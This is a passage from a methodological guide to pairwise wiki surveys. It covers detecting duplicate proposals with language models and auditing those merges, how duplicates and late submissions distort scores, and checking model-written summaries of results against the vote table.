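Velez chose ratings because pairwise choices fit badly when several options can deserve the same weight, as when a person believes two rumours at once. But respondents can also rate every issue as extremely important, which gives a council with a limited budget little help in setting priorities, whereas a pairwise survey makes them choose. The two methods also collect data in nearly opposite ways. All Our Ideas shows pairs with few votes more often, to learn something about every option, while Velez's bandit algorithm more often shows items that already have high ratings. The bandit therefore estimates the leaders precisely and the rest poorly, and an item that gets a few low ratings early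 on may be shown too rarely to recover.

### Dynamic Surveys

*Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which people vote on themes that a model builds from their answers. After a respondent answers the survey's one open question, GPT-4o writes her a follow-up. While she replies, the model compares her first answer with the existing themes, adds it to any that fit and creates new themes for whatever they don't cover. She then rates her agreement with each theme on a five-point scale and ranks all the themes by their value to the group. If her ranking differs sharply from everyone else's, the site asks her to explain why.

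The system orders the themes using an adjusted Borda count, a voting rule that gives a theme more points the higher people rank it. The adjustment lowers the score of a theme that few people have seen, so a theme near the bottom may be either unpopular or new.

The researchers tested the system for a week each in two student surveys:

| | Questions for a tech recruiter | Gaps in the engineering curriculum |
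|---|---|---|
| Students | 52 | 41 |
| Themes | 6 | 9 |
| Average fit of answers to themes | 83.8 | 92.7 |
| Students who completed a questionnaire afterwards | 18 | 26 |
| Interviews | 1 recruiter | 3 department administrators |

Team members scored how well each answer fit its theme, giving one point if it clearly belonged, half a point if it was loosely related and none if it did not belong. One student's question about how well course material carries over to real jobs got no points because GPT-4o had put it under interview and training processes.

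These averages give every theme equal weight, whatever its size. Two themes held a single answer each and scored 100, but the model had probably created them for those answers. Weighting by the number of answers gives about 88 for the first survey and 92 for the second, so the conclusion hardly changes. A bigger problem is that the measure covers only the answers inside a theme. The score would not fall if the model left an answer out of a theme where it belonged, or split one theme into two. The curriculum survey had separate themes for skills levelling in introductory courses, missing prerequisite knowledge and difficulty progression in programming courses. These seem to overlap, and one administrator found that a few themes were not distinct enough for her purposes.

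In the questionnaires, 70.8% of students agreed that the themes were clear, coherent and distinct. Some of the 44 presumably skipped the question, since 70.8% of 44 is not a whole number. Many liked the follow-up questions and seeing what others thought, but a few found the survey too long, especially as the number of themes grew. When the researchers later applied the same clustering to the follow-up answers, they found additional themes, such as mentorship in the curriculum survey. Participants had not been able to vote on these because the live system used only the first answers.

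All four interviewees valued the reports. One administrator said that if she sorted the complaints herself, she might make excuses for the problems they described, whereas GPT had no feelings to hurt. This is a fair argument for involving a model when staff would otherwise be judging criticism of their own work, but nobody tested whether the model's sorting was unbiased.

Lei and colleagues describe no comparison group, so the students' report that they shared deeper thoughts than in other feedback surveys relies on their memory of those surveys. The follow-up question alone or the novelty of the site might have produced that effect, without any clustering. Fewer than half of the 93 students returned the questionnaire, and those who enjoyed the survey may have been more willing to do so. The researchers also warn that people tend to agree with statements put to them. A better test would randomly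 assign students to an ordinary open question, the same question with a follow-up, or the full system. Researchers could also ask people who had not seen GPT-4o's themes to sort the same answers, to test whether the model did better or worse than a person.

Dynamic Surveys differs from a pairwise wiki survey mainly in that people vote on the model's headings, while New Yorkers voted on a resident's own sentence about fracking. The system doesn't need to reject duplicates, since each answer can join a theme, but a badly drawn theme changes the result as well as how it reads. Ranking everything is also practical only for short lists, whereas pairwise voting can handle a list as long as New York's 269 options. Dynamic Surveys has the advantage of needing no starting options, because the first answer creates the first themes.

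### How reliable models are with short comments

The Santa Cruz figures are the most direct evidence here on sorting short answers during a live survey, but they come from fewer than a hundred students and a 2024 model. Velez cites research by Mellon and colleagues on a related task, sorting open answers about the most important issue. Language models did about as well as programs trained on thousands of examples, and slightly worse than people. However, that task used broad categories, and a model that can identify two answers as being about taxes may not be able to identify whether they propose the same tax.

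Newer models are at least consistent from one run to the next. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) used four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, to decide whether short comments were fact-checks. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Each model's two runs agreed at 0.88 on average, but different models agreed at only 0.64. Trained student assistants started at 0.43 on a first batch of 100 comments. The task was yes-or-no labelling rather than a search for duplicates, but the results suggest two precautions. Running the same model twice is a weak check because it will mostly repeat its own mistakes, so the second check should come from a different model. Two members of staff also need a written rule and some practice before their judgements can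 serve as the standard for a model.

Small differences in how models summarise can also change the pool. When Velez gave the same answers to GPT-4 and to Mixtral, a freely available model, their issue labels were identical or comparable 97% of the time. But Mixtral tended to label everything about the border "Immigration", while GPT-4 kept "Border Security" and "Legal Immigration" separate. Neither is wrong, but Mixtral would give voters one option where GPT-4 would give them several. In a live test with 100 participants, Mixtral combined two issues into one item four times.

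### Auditing the merges

Since published accuracy figures come from other tasks, the council has to measure its own error rate. Suppose the submissions contain 60 pairs that really are duplicates. The model flags 50 pairs, and 40 of those are right. Two numbers describe its performance:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates: 40 ÷ 50 = 80%.
- *Recall* is the share of real duplicates that the model flagged: 40 ÷ 60 = 67%.

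The model has made 10 false merges and missed 20 duplicates. Overall accuracy would hide both kinds of error. If the model checked 1,200 pairs, it judged 1,170 correctly, or 97.5%, but a program that never flagged a duplicate would score 95%.

Precision is easy to check, because the staff can read all 50 flagged pairs. Recall is harder, because nobody knows at the start that there are 60 duplicates, but the staff can estimate it by reading a random sample of the other 1,150 pairs. If they read 230 of them, one in five, and find 4 duplicates, the model probably missed about 20. This estimate is rough, because finding 4 in such a sample is compatible with about 5 to 50 missed duplicates, so recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 90%. It also covers only pairs that reached the model, so someone should also read through the pool theme by theme to catch duplicates that the shortlist left out.

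The reviewers should judge each pair before they see the model's verdict. A council could copy the design used in *When Models Disagree* (2026), in which people labelled 40 public comments on their own, then saw four models' labels and decided whether to change theirs. Keeping people's first and final answers lets the organiser see how often the models' labels helped people notice something they had overlooked, and how often people may simply have gone along with the models.

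A false merge harms participants more than a missed duplicate. The resident's idea never comes up for a vote, she probably won't find out, and no later analysis can recover votes that nobody cast. If a model had wrongly merged 10 of New York's 244 approved submissions at random, there would have been about a 29% chance of losing at least one of the eight that reached the top ten. Missed duplicates mostly just make the scores a little less certain. With 20,000 votes, adding 20 needless options to a pool of 200 widens the margin of error only from ±6.9 to ±7.3 points. Duplicates can also distort the scores, but the organiser can still find them and allow for them after voting closes. The council should therefore aim for high precision and accept lower recall, for example by merging only when two different models and a member of staff agree.

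Organised campaigns are the exception, because hundreds of copies of one proposal would overwhelm the pool. *DOCKET* (2026) looked for near-identical texts among 10.79 million public comments on proposed rules in the United States. Of the groups it formed, 98.7% contained a single comment, but 424 large groups held 20.3% of all the comments, and the largest had 98,422. *DOCKET* used MinHash, which quickly estimates how much wording two texts share and needs no language model. MinHash is unlikely to merge two ideas just because they share a topic, but it can group opposite proposals that differ by one word, so a person should glance at each group before merging it. It will also miss a campaign whose supporters, or their chatbots, reword the text each time.

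## Scoring options when some are duplicates and some arrive late

Even a careful council will miss some duplicates, and residents will keep adding proposals until voting closes. How much this harms the ranking depends on how the organiser turns votes into scores. Salganik and Levy used a quick formula for the live website and a slower statistical model for their paper.

### From votes to scores

The website's formula adds one win and one loss to an option's record and takes the percentage of wins:

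> score = 100 × (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2)

The score adds one win and one loss to each option's record, so a new option starts at 50, and one that has won its only three contests gets 80 instead of 100. After a few dozen votes, the extra win and loss hardly matter. Salganik and Levy name two weaknesses of this method. First, someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. Second, a win over the most popular option counts the same as a win over the least popular, so an option that happened to meet weak opponents looks better than it is.

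Their model avoids both problems by estimating how much each respondent values each option. This value is the option's latent strength for that respondent, latent because nobody can observe it directly. If θ(r, a) is the strength of option a for respondent r, the chance that she picks a over b depends on the difference between the two strengths:

> P(r picks a over b) = Φ(θ(r, a) − θ(r, b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84% and a difference of 2 gives 98%. Statisticians call this a probit model. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve and in practice gives nearly the same estimates.

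The New York analysis covered 1,397 sessions and 269 options, which makes about 375,000 strengths to estimate from 26,604 votes. Most respondents never saw most of the options. To fill the gaps, the model assumes that respondents' strengths for option k follow a bell curve around an average, μ(k), with a standard deviation of 1:

> θ(r, k) ~ Normal(μ(k), 1)

A respondent's votes on an option move her estimate away from the average. When she has never seen the option, her estimate depends only on the average, which was the case for about 90% of the strengths in both surveys. The averages have a prior, an assumption made before seeing any votes, which is a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 4. It is wide enough for the votes to determine nearly everything. These layers make the model hierarchical. Since only differences between strengths affect the votes, Salganik and Levy fix one option's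 average at 0.

The score then follows from the strengths:

> score of i = 100 × the average of Φ(θ(r, i) − θ(r, k)) over all respondents r and all other options k

Disagreement between respondents pulls scores towards 50. Suppose "Run buses until midnight" is on average one unit stronger than "Show live arrival times at every stop". A resident with average views would pick midnight buses 84% of the time. Because residents' views vary around the average, midnight buses would be picked only 72% of the time across all residents.

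The model took about 36 hours to run for each survey on a fast desktop computer, so the website could not use it to update scores after each vote. Its scores correlated with the quick formula's at about 0.95 in both surveys. The quick formula is therefore good enough for a live display, though with a correlation of 0.95 across 269 options, the two methods could still rank the top options differently.

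A statistical model matters less when every option meets a fair sample of opponents. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) define the score in the same way. They prove that counting wins against random opponents needs few more votes than the best method based on a model like Bradley–Terry, as long as no contest is close to certain. Their proof assumes independent votes, but a wiki survey gets many of its votes from a few people.

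### How new options catch up

All Our Ideas uses what Salganik and Levy call a "catch up" algorithm to favour pairs with few votes. It gives each pair a weight of 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of votes on that pair so far, and draws pairs in proportion to their weights, subject to the cap on any single pair.

Suppose a pool has 92 options and each pair has had four votes. A resident then adds a new option, which forms 92 new pairs, each with a weight of 1, while each old pair has a weight of 0.2. The new option will appear in about 10% of the next pairs, compared with 2% for each of the others.

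The algorithm boosts new options much less when the pool is large. New York's 269 options made 36,046 possible pairs, more than the number of valid votes, so by the end most pairs had received one vote or none. A new pair had a weight of 1 and most old pairs had a weight of 1 or ½, so an option added at that point would have appeared only about one and a half times as often as an established one.

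Counting votes on each option instead of each pair would help new options more. *implementing active ranking* (2026), a developer's account of choosing pairs, includes such a weight, 1 ÷ √((1 + *n*ₐ)(1 + *n*ᵦ)), where *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the number of times each option has already appeared. If established options had 198 appearances each, as New York's did on average, a new option would appear about 14 times as often as an established one under this weight alone. The developer multiplies it by two others, which favour pairs close together in the ranking and pairs near the top. These suit an organiser who only needs to know the best few options. However, leading options would then be compared mostly with each other, so a plain win share would understate their popularity, and the organiser would need a model that accounts for the strength of each option's opponents.

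### How a duplicate can change the leader

Suppose the bus survey has three options: A, "Run buses until midnight"; B, "Make buses free for under-18s"; and C, "Show live arrival times at every stop". A beats B in 45% of votes, A beats C in 75%, and B beats C in 60%. A's score is the average of 45 and 75, which is 60. Now suppose residents submit two more versions of B and the council's screening misses both. When two versions of B are paired, each wins half the time.

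| | B entered once | B entered twice | B entered three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: midnight buses | 60 | 55 | 52.5 |
| B: free fares (each version) | 57.5 | 55 | 53.75 |
| C: live arrival times | 32.5 | 35 | 36.25 |

Free fares moves from second place to first although nobody has changed their mind. Each extra copy of free fares adds an opponent that narrowly beats midnight buses, so a smaller share of midnight buses' contests are against live arrival times, which it beats easily. A copy lowers free fares' own score less, because a 50–50 contest with itself is not far below its average.

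Ordinary disagreement is enough to produce these percentages. They would occur if 40% of residents ranked the options A, C, B; 30% ranked them B, A, C; 25% ranked them B, C, A; and 5% ranked them A, B, C. Free fares is then the first choice of 55% and the last choice of 40%, while midnight buses is more widely acceptable. The near-twins help each other in a pairwise survey with these preferences, whereas vote splitting usually hurts a candidate with a near-twin in an election where people choose one name.

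Duplicates of one option can also change which of two others ranks higher. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which option a leads, b is second and c is last. Adding a copy of c puts b in the lead, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45%. On a wiki survey's scale, a falls from 54.5 to 51.3 and b rises from 50 to 54.7. A campaigner could therefore help a favourite by submitting new versions of an option it beats, and the council might not notice which option those submissions help.

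### When duplicates cannot change the order

Such reversals can't happen if a single scale of strength fits all the votes. Each option then has one number, and the chance that one option beats another rises with the difference between their numbers. If midnight buses has a higher number than free fares, it does better than free fares against every opponent and is more likely to win when the two meet, so adding copies of any opponent can't put free fares ahead. Heckel and colleagues note more generally that under the Bradley–Terry and probit models, ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by strength.

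The votes in the bus example do not fit one scale. Free fares beats midnight buses, but it wins only 60% of its contests against live arrival times, while midnight buses wins 75%. On one scale, free fares would have the higher percentage.

Duplicates can change the scores even when they don't change the ranking. Suppose a single scale does fit, with A beating B two times in three, B beating C two times in three, and A beating C four times in five. The scores are 73, 50 and 27. If C enters the pool three times, they become 77, 58 and 38. B gains eight points because the pool now contains more copies of a weak option. This could mislead an organiser who announces that every option above 55 will go to the council, or who compares scores between two surveys.

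A one-scale model can be fitted to votes that don't lie on one scale. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, when every pair has equal data, the usual way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their average win rates, so it has the same weakness as a plain win share. Their theorem does not cover Salganik and Levy's hierarchical model, but that model doesn't account for duplicates either. Until a resident votes on the second version of free fares, the model treats her opinion of it as unrelated to how far her opinion of the first differs from the average.

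### Scores that allow for duplicates

Once the council has identified the duplicates, it can count all versions of a proposal as one opponent. Midnight buses then gets 45% against free fares and 75% against live arrival times, and the average restores its score of 60. The council can also pool the votes on the three versions of free fares, ignoring contests between them, to get a single score of 57.5. It can do all of this after voting closes, without discarding any resident's wording.

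Procaccia and colleagues automate the same idea. They study chatbots trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, where near-identical answers are common. Their method gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other in the data. For example, on a square, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth answer at (0.9, 1), very close to the third, takes most of that answer's weight. The pair together has 0.42, and the other two drop only to 0.34 and 0.24. When fitting the model, the method counts each comparison according to the weights of both answers. They prove that adding a close enough copy changes the resulting values only slightly.

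They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which they also used to simulate three types of reader with different tastes for food, art and romance. Adding near-copies moved the highest average value from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the averages under the weighted method. Because the readers were simulated and the researchers designed the duplicates to cause trouble, the test doesn't measure how often duplicates distort real surveys.

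The proof assumes that people value answers similarly when the answers' embeddings are close, which is an unsafe assumption in a wiki survey. A proposal to raise parking charges and a proposal never to raise them have very close embeddings, so the method would make them share their weight. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, gives general rules for sharing weight between similar items and suggests using them for the questions in voting advice applications, where the same difficulty could arise. The council should therefore base its weights on duplicates that a person has confirmed.

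Another approach is to rely on direct contests between pairs of options. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that adding or removing other entries cannot change which of two entries wins a majority when they meet. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) discusses two of the voting rules that build on such majorities, Ranked Pairs and Schulze. If one option beats every other directly, both rules choose it. Both are also immune to perfect clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, this immunity does not extend to near-clones in general. But in votes from Scottish local elections, small citizen juries and figure skating, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner.

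Researchers who rank AI models have developed related methods. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that copies can distort plain averages and Elo, the rating system used in chess, but not Nash averaging. In Nash averaging, two imaginary players each secretly pick an option and want it to win. Each option is then rated by its average result against the mix of options the players would choose. In the bus example, both would always pick free fares, since it beats everything else, so each option's rating is its result against free fares: 50 for free fares itself, 45 for midnight buses and 40 for live arrival times. Adding further copies would not change these ratings. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes a similar method that also withstands copies weaker than the original, which would include clumsily worded versions of a popular proposal.

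Free fares wins under all these rules, even when it enters only once, whereas midnight buses wins on the score. A council that adopts one of these rules changes what it means by the best option, from the one that does best on average to the one that wins direct majorities. Direct majorities also need far more data, because 20,000 votes on 96 options give each pair only about four votes. A second round among the five leading options is more practical. It would have only ten pairs, so 2,000 votes would give each pair about 200, with a margin of error of about ±7 points.

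### Options that arrive late

In a hypothetical survey, residents like all 136 options equally, so every option has a true score of 50 and any difference in the results is due to chance. The 92 starting options have 400 votes each, while the 44 submissions arrived late and have 25 each. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an option's measured score and its true one, is about 50 ÷ √*n* points for *n* votes, or 2.5 points for a starting option and 10 for a submission.

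The highest of many chance results is usually well above the average, by about 2.5 standard errors for the 92 starting options and 2.2 for the 44 submissions. The best starting option should therefore score about 56 and the best submission about 72. About nine submissions would win at least 15 of their 25 votes and score 60 or more, which almost no starting option could do. The council might then announce that residents had better ideas than its staff, because submissions would fill nearly all of the top ten, but they would fill nearly all of the bottom ten too. Chance may also explain some of the wide spread in scores that Salganik and Levy found among submissions.

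Shrinkage corrects for this by moving every score towards the average, and moving it further when there are fewer votes behind it:

> corrected score = 50 + (measured score − 50) × T² ÷ (T² + E²)

E is the option's standard error and T is the true spread, the standard deviation the scores would have with unlimited votes. The organiser can estimate T² by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the measured scores. If the submissions' scores have a standard deviation of 12.8 points and chance alone would produce one of 10, T is √(12.8² − 10²), or about 8. In the hypothetical survey, chance accounts for the whole spread, so T is about 0 and every option's score returns to 50.

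In a real survey, some options are better than others. The table applies the correction to the same two leaders under different true spreads:

| | Best starting option | Best submission |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 400 | 25 |
| Wins | 224 | 18 |
| Plain win share | 56 | 72 |
| Website's formula | 56.0 | 70.4 |
| Corrected, true spread of 8 points | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Corrected, true spread of 4 points | 54.3 | 53.0 |
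| Corrected, no true spread | 50 | 50 |

If the true spread is 8 points, the submission still leads by about 3 points and has roughly a two in three chance of being the better option, but if the spread is 4, the starting option leads. The website's formula barely corrects the submission's score because it adds only two imaginary votes, whereas assuming a true spread of 8 points is equivalent to adding 39, half of them wins.

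Salganik and Levy's model would not help much more. It borrows information across respondents but hardly any across options, because its wide prior makes nearly every win rate equally plausible before any votes are counted. It does provide a 95% interval for each score, which would show how uncertain a score based on 25 votes is.

*Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) tested this sort of correction on a survey that the *Washington Post* ran on All Our Ideas. Readers compared 67 political figures two at a time, choosing 143,704 times which had had the worse year. The researchers fitted models to small samples of the votes and predicted the rest. Shrinkage greatly reduced errors in predicting single contests when samples were small, and it improved estimated win rates even in fairly large samples. They did not test a survey in which some options had arrived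 late.

Shrinking every score towards 50 also assumes that starting options and submissions are equally good on average. In New York and at the OECD, submissions had a lower average and a wider spread. The council could instead shrink each group towards its own average. This would lower most submissions' scores a little further, but using a larger T for submissions would pull the outstanding ones down less. Since this choice affects whether starting options or submissions rank highest, the council should make it before seeing the results and publish the uncorrected scores too.

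A minimum vote count is easier to explain. If the council ranks only options with at least 200 votes, the standard error is at most about 3.5 points, and the best of 44 equally good submissions would score about 58 instead of 72. But none of the late submissions would qualify yet. Bringing all 44 up to 200 votes would take 3,850 to 7,700 more votes, depending on how often they were paired with each other, so the council would have to stop accepting submissions well before voting ends.

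Neither correction helps if the voters have changed. Salganik and Levy warn that their model uses the votes of people who came after a late option was added to estimate what earlier respondents think of it. If a cycling club shares the link in the last week and one of its members proposes bike racks on buses, most of the votes on that proposal may come from cyclists. The council can check by recalculating the starting options' scores using only the votes cast after the proposal was added. If the score for "Let people take bikes on the bus" also rose sharply that week, the high score for bike racks probably reflects who was voting.

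## Explaining the results with a language model

When voting closes, the council has a table with one row for each option, and a language model can turn it into a page of plain English in seconds. But models sometimes get sums wrong or invent reasons for the votes. The council can prevent many of these mistakes by calculating every figure in ordinary code and using the model only for the wording.

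### From the table to a signed page

The code calculates each option's score (its estimated chance of beating another option drawn at random), the 95% range around that score, and the option's number of votes. It also records when the option joined the pool and marks which differences between options are too large to attribute to chance.

Subgroup results need planning, because a site without logins has no record of who is voting. The council could put a separate link in the village newsletter, or ask voters for their age band at the end. It should choose the groups before it looks at any results. Comparing 60 options across ten groups means 600 comparisons, and about 30 of them would appear statistically significant at the usual 95% level by chance even if the groups agreed on everything.

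The code then lists what the page has to cover: the five highest options, the three lowest, and any option that one group scored very differently from everyone else. Without such a list, a request for "the key findings" leaves the choice of what to omit to the model. The model gets the table, the list and a prompt such as this:

> Explain these results to residents who have not seen the survey. Use only the table. A score is the chance that an option beats another option drawn at random, not a percentage of residents. After each sentence, give the numbers of the options it is based on. Copy figures exactly and do not calculate new ones. Say that one option is ahead of another only if the table marks the difference as clear. Do not give reasons for anyone's vote. Cover every item on the list.

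The option numbers let a reader trace any sentence to the rows it is based on. In *Strengthening democracy*, Koshy and Mordue (2025) did something similar with debates on three Canadian bills. They had GPT-4o mini extract policy recommendations from the transcripts, checked them by hand and printed a quotation from the debate beside each one. A quotation shows only that somebody made the point, whereas a row in the council's table also shows how the option did in the voting.

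A short program can first check that every sentence names an option, that every figure appears in the rows named, and that nothing on the list is missing. It would still pass "67% of residents want later buses" if the writer had misread a score of 67. To catch errors of meaning, the council can give a second model one sentence at a time with its rows and ask whether the rows support it. *Faithful by Design* (2026) describes this kind of check on 1,800 model-written summaries of clinical trials. A small model estimated the probability that the trial record implied each sentence, and a summary's mark was the share of sentences above 0.5. The council should instead send the page back if any sentence is unsupported, because a ten-sentence page with a false headline could still get a mark of 90%.

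The checking model makes mistakes too. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several such models with an annotator who had labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate model's verdicts differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the data set, and the least accurate model's on up to 29%. Even with a 10% error rate, if errors are independent, a page of ten sentences has about a 65% chance of at least one wrong verdict. A member of staff therefore has to read every sentence beside its rows and sign it off by name. The reading takes a few minutes for a single page. The council publishes the table, the prompt and the model's version with the page.

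### Five options, explained badly and well

Suppose the council's pool has 60 options, including these five. The scores are plain win shares.

| No. | Option | Joined | Votes | Wins | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Run buses until midnight | Start | 900 | 603 | 67 | 64–70 |
| 9 | Make buses free for under-18s | Start | 900 | 522 | 58 | 55–61 |
| 17 | Make buses free for over-65s | Week 2 | 700 | 378 | 54 | 50–58 |
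| 23 | Let people in the villages book a minibus by phone | Start | 880 | 308 | 35 | 32–38 |
| 41 | Put a guard on the night bus | Week 6 | 49 | 35 | 71 | 59–84 |

Of the 880 votes on the minibus, 110 came through the link in the village newsletter, and the minibus won 79 of those. A model without the instructions above might write:

> Two thirds of residents want buses to run until midnight. Safety matters even more to them. A guard on the night bus came first with 71%, because women feel unsafe travelling after dark. Fares were the strongest theme overall, with 900 wins against 603 for later buses. Residents showed little interest in the villages.

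Every sentence in this paragraph is wrong, even though nearly every figure is in the table or follows from it. A score of 67 means that midnight buses win about two contests in three. The share of residents who want later buses could be much higher or lower.

The guard's score comes from 49 votes, and its range includes the entire range for midnight buses. If the true spread of scores is 8 points, shrinkage towards the average lowers the guard's score to about 62 and the score for midnight buses only to 66. The explanation about women is made up. The table contains neither the voters' sex nor their reasons, but the model was trained on many articles that connect night buses with women's safety. To learn voters' reasons, the council has to ask for them, perhaps with an optional box after a vote or by interviewing a few residents.

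Fares seem strong because the theme has two options and the model added up their wins. Together they won 900 of 1,600 contests, or 56%, while midnight buses won 67%. Three more proposals for free travel from residents would have raised the total even if nobody liked the idea more. An average, on the other hand, can hide one very popular proposal among several weak ones. A summary is safer if it names the options under each heading and gives their separate scores.

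The last sentence turns a low score for one proposal into a lack of interest in a whole part of the district. The minibus scored 72 among people who used the newsletter link and 30 among everyone else. Villagers are a small share of the voters, so their favourite could easily finish near the bottom of the list. A corrected version might read:

> "Run buses until midnight" scored 67, so it would beat another option about two times in three (option 4). "Put a guard on the night bus" scored 71, but it was added late and has only 49 votes, too few to tell whether it ranks above or below midnight buses (options 4 and 41). Free travel scored 58 for under-18s and 54 for over-65s (options 9 and 17). The village minibus scored 35 overall, but 72 among people who found the survey through the village newsletter (option 23). The votes do not record anyone's reasons (all options).

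This version has no narrative, and the person who approves it may want to ask the model for something livelier, but any rewrite has to go through the checks again.

People explaining wiki survey results face the same choices as a language model. The OpenRefine project, which makes a free program for cleaning data, used All Our Ideas to ask users which features they wanted. In *Results from the Feature Prioritization Survey 2024*, the organiser reported 9,077 votes from 109 people, labelled each option as a starting option or a submission, and put a warning on options with few votes. He also described scores below 35 as possibly "more niche requests or less urgent needs", although readers can't tell from a low score whether a few people badly need a feature or nobody cares about it.

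A reader replied that the top option, which scored 76 from 208 votes, did not need its warning. Its margin of error is about ±6 points, so he was right that it was popular, and a printed range would have made that clear without a warning. He also noticed, from figures the organiser had posted on the most active voters, that three people had cast more than a quarter of all the votes. The organiser shared the raw data on request.

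### How governments have tested models on public comments

Most published tests use free-text comments, which are harder to summarise than a table of scores. These tests are still useful to the council because a model explaining a wiki survey also has to group options and decide what to mention.

The British government has built a tool called Consult, which generates themes from consultation responses, combines similar ones, rewords them neutrally and then assigns themes to each response (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Consult*). In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Policy staff first approved the themes. Six reviewers then divided up the responses to six questions, and each corrected the themes that Consult had assigned to their share.

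The evaluators measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the two measures used earlier for merges:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 0.8. The average F1 was 0.76, and reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier evaluation, two people working on the same responses had an F1 of 0.81 and chose identical themes 62% of the time. This means that much of the disagreement between Consult and reviewers comes from the task itself.

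The Department for Transport developed a similar tool, CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is especially informative because it covers both blind tests, in which the people analysing the responses never saw the tool's work, and live pilots, in which they started from that work and changed what they disagreed with.

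| Test | Did people see the model's answers? | Human themes that the model found | F1 for assigning themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation | Yes | Not measured | 0.76 |
| CAT, blind tests | No | 75% | 0.75 |
| CAT, live pilots | Yes | 90% | 0.93 |

The questions differed between the blind and live tests, which may explain some of the jump from 0.75 to 0.93. People who see an answer first are also likely to accept it when another would do just as well, and Consult's reviewers spent a median of only 23 seconds on each response. The blind figures better show how a model performs by itself, though a model also judged which themes matched in those tests. On the questions where two people had analysed the same data, CAT generally agreed with those people at least as well as they agreed with each other.

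Consult did better on a later consultation, the Independent Water Commission's call for views. The government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers.

An F1 score is a poor guide to whether the headline result is right. Makinson and colleagues describe the Scottish rankings as near-identical, and on average a theme's rank differed by about one place or less. But on the question they chose as an illustration, Consult and the reviewers ranked the top two themes in opposite order. Consult counted 318 responses for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329, so a press release based on Consult's figures would have named a different winner. On two other questions, a theme's rank differed by five places.

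Consult was also poor at identifying gaps in its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, but others marked themes missing from the list. The reviewers later recalled that Consult had found most of these themes at first but lost them when it shortened its list. An organiser who asks a model to reduce 60 options to six headings should therefore keep the full list and check which options fit none of the headings.

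Reviewers said they also chose "Other" because they needed somewhere to put negative responses. Neutral headings may have contributed, since they don't distinguish support from opposition. If a summary of the bus survey called parking charges a popular theme, the council would not know from it whether to raise them.

Human analysts also miss things, especially when they read only a sample. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. A view held by 1% of people has about a 22% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 150. CAT processes every response and searches separately for rare themes. The department found no sign that it was less accurate for particular demographic groups. Staff still read a random sample to catch what the tool has missed.

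Outside these evaluations, the evidence is mostly practitioners' experience. The State of California used a language model to explore 2,477 comments from 1,469 of its employees, and its staff report that people had to stay involved to catch errors. Go Vocal, which sells consultation software, warns customers that its summaries may contain invented information, exaggerate some themes and misread irony or dialect. It tells them to check important findings against the original contributions, which its software lists on the same screen as the summaries.

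### Whether summaries leave out minority views

Polis, a consultation site where people agree or disagree with each other's statements, dates from around 2012, when its developers thought language software was too unreliable for short texts. Researchers who tried language models with it in 2023 saw a risk that the models' summaries would favour the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) has since measured this risk on a larger scale.

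The researchers asked 300 Americans for a written opinion on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on criteria that included how well it represented that opinion. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person would rate a summary. They then used it to score 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62, and giving a model more than about 100 opinions brought little improvement.

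To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. On tariffs, the summaries' representation scores were up to 0.08 lower for participants who thought so, which is about the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

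The researchers also used embeddings to find opinions unlike the others, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Here the average gaps were 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. The two methods picked out mostly different people, and random groups of similar size showed almost no gap.

These gaps depend on DeliberationJudge's ratings, which correlated with people's at only about 0.48. It may give low ratings to vague or unusual opinions whatever the summary contains, and the random groups don't rule that out. A stronger test would have people with minority opinions rate the summaries.

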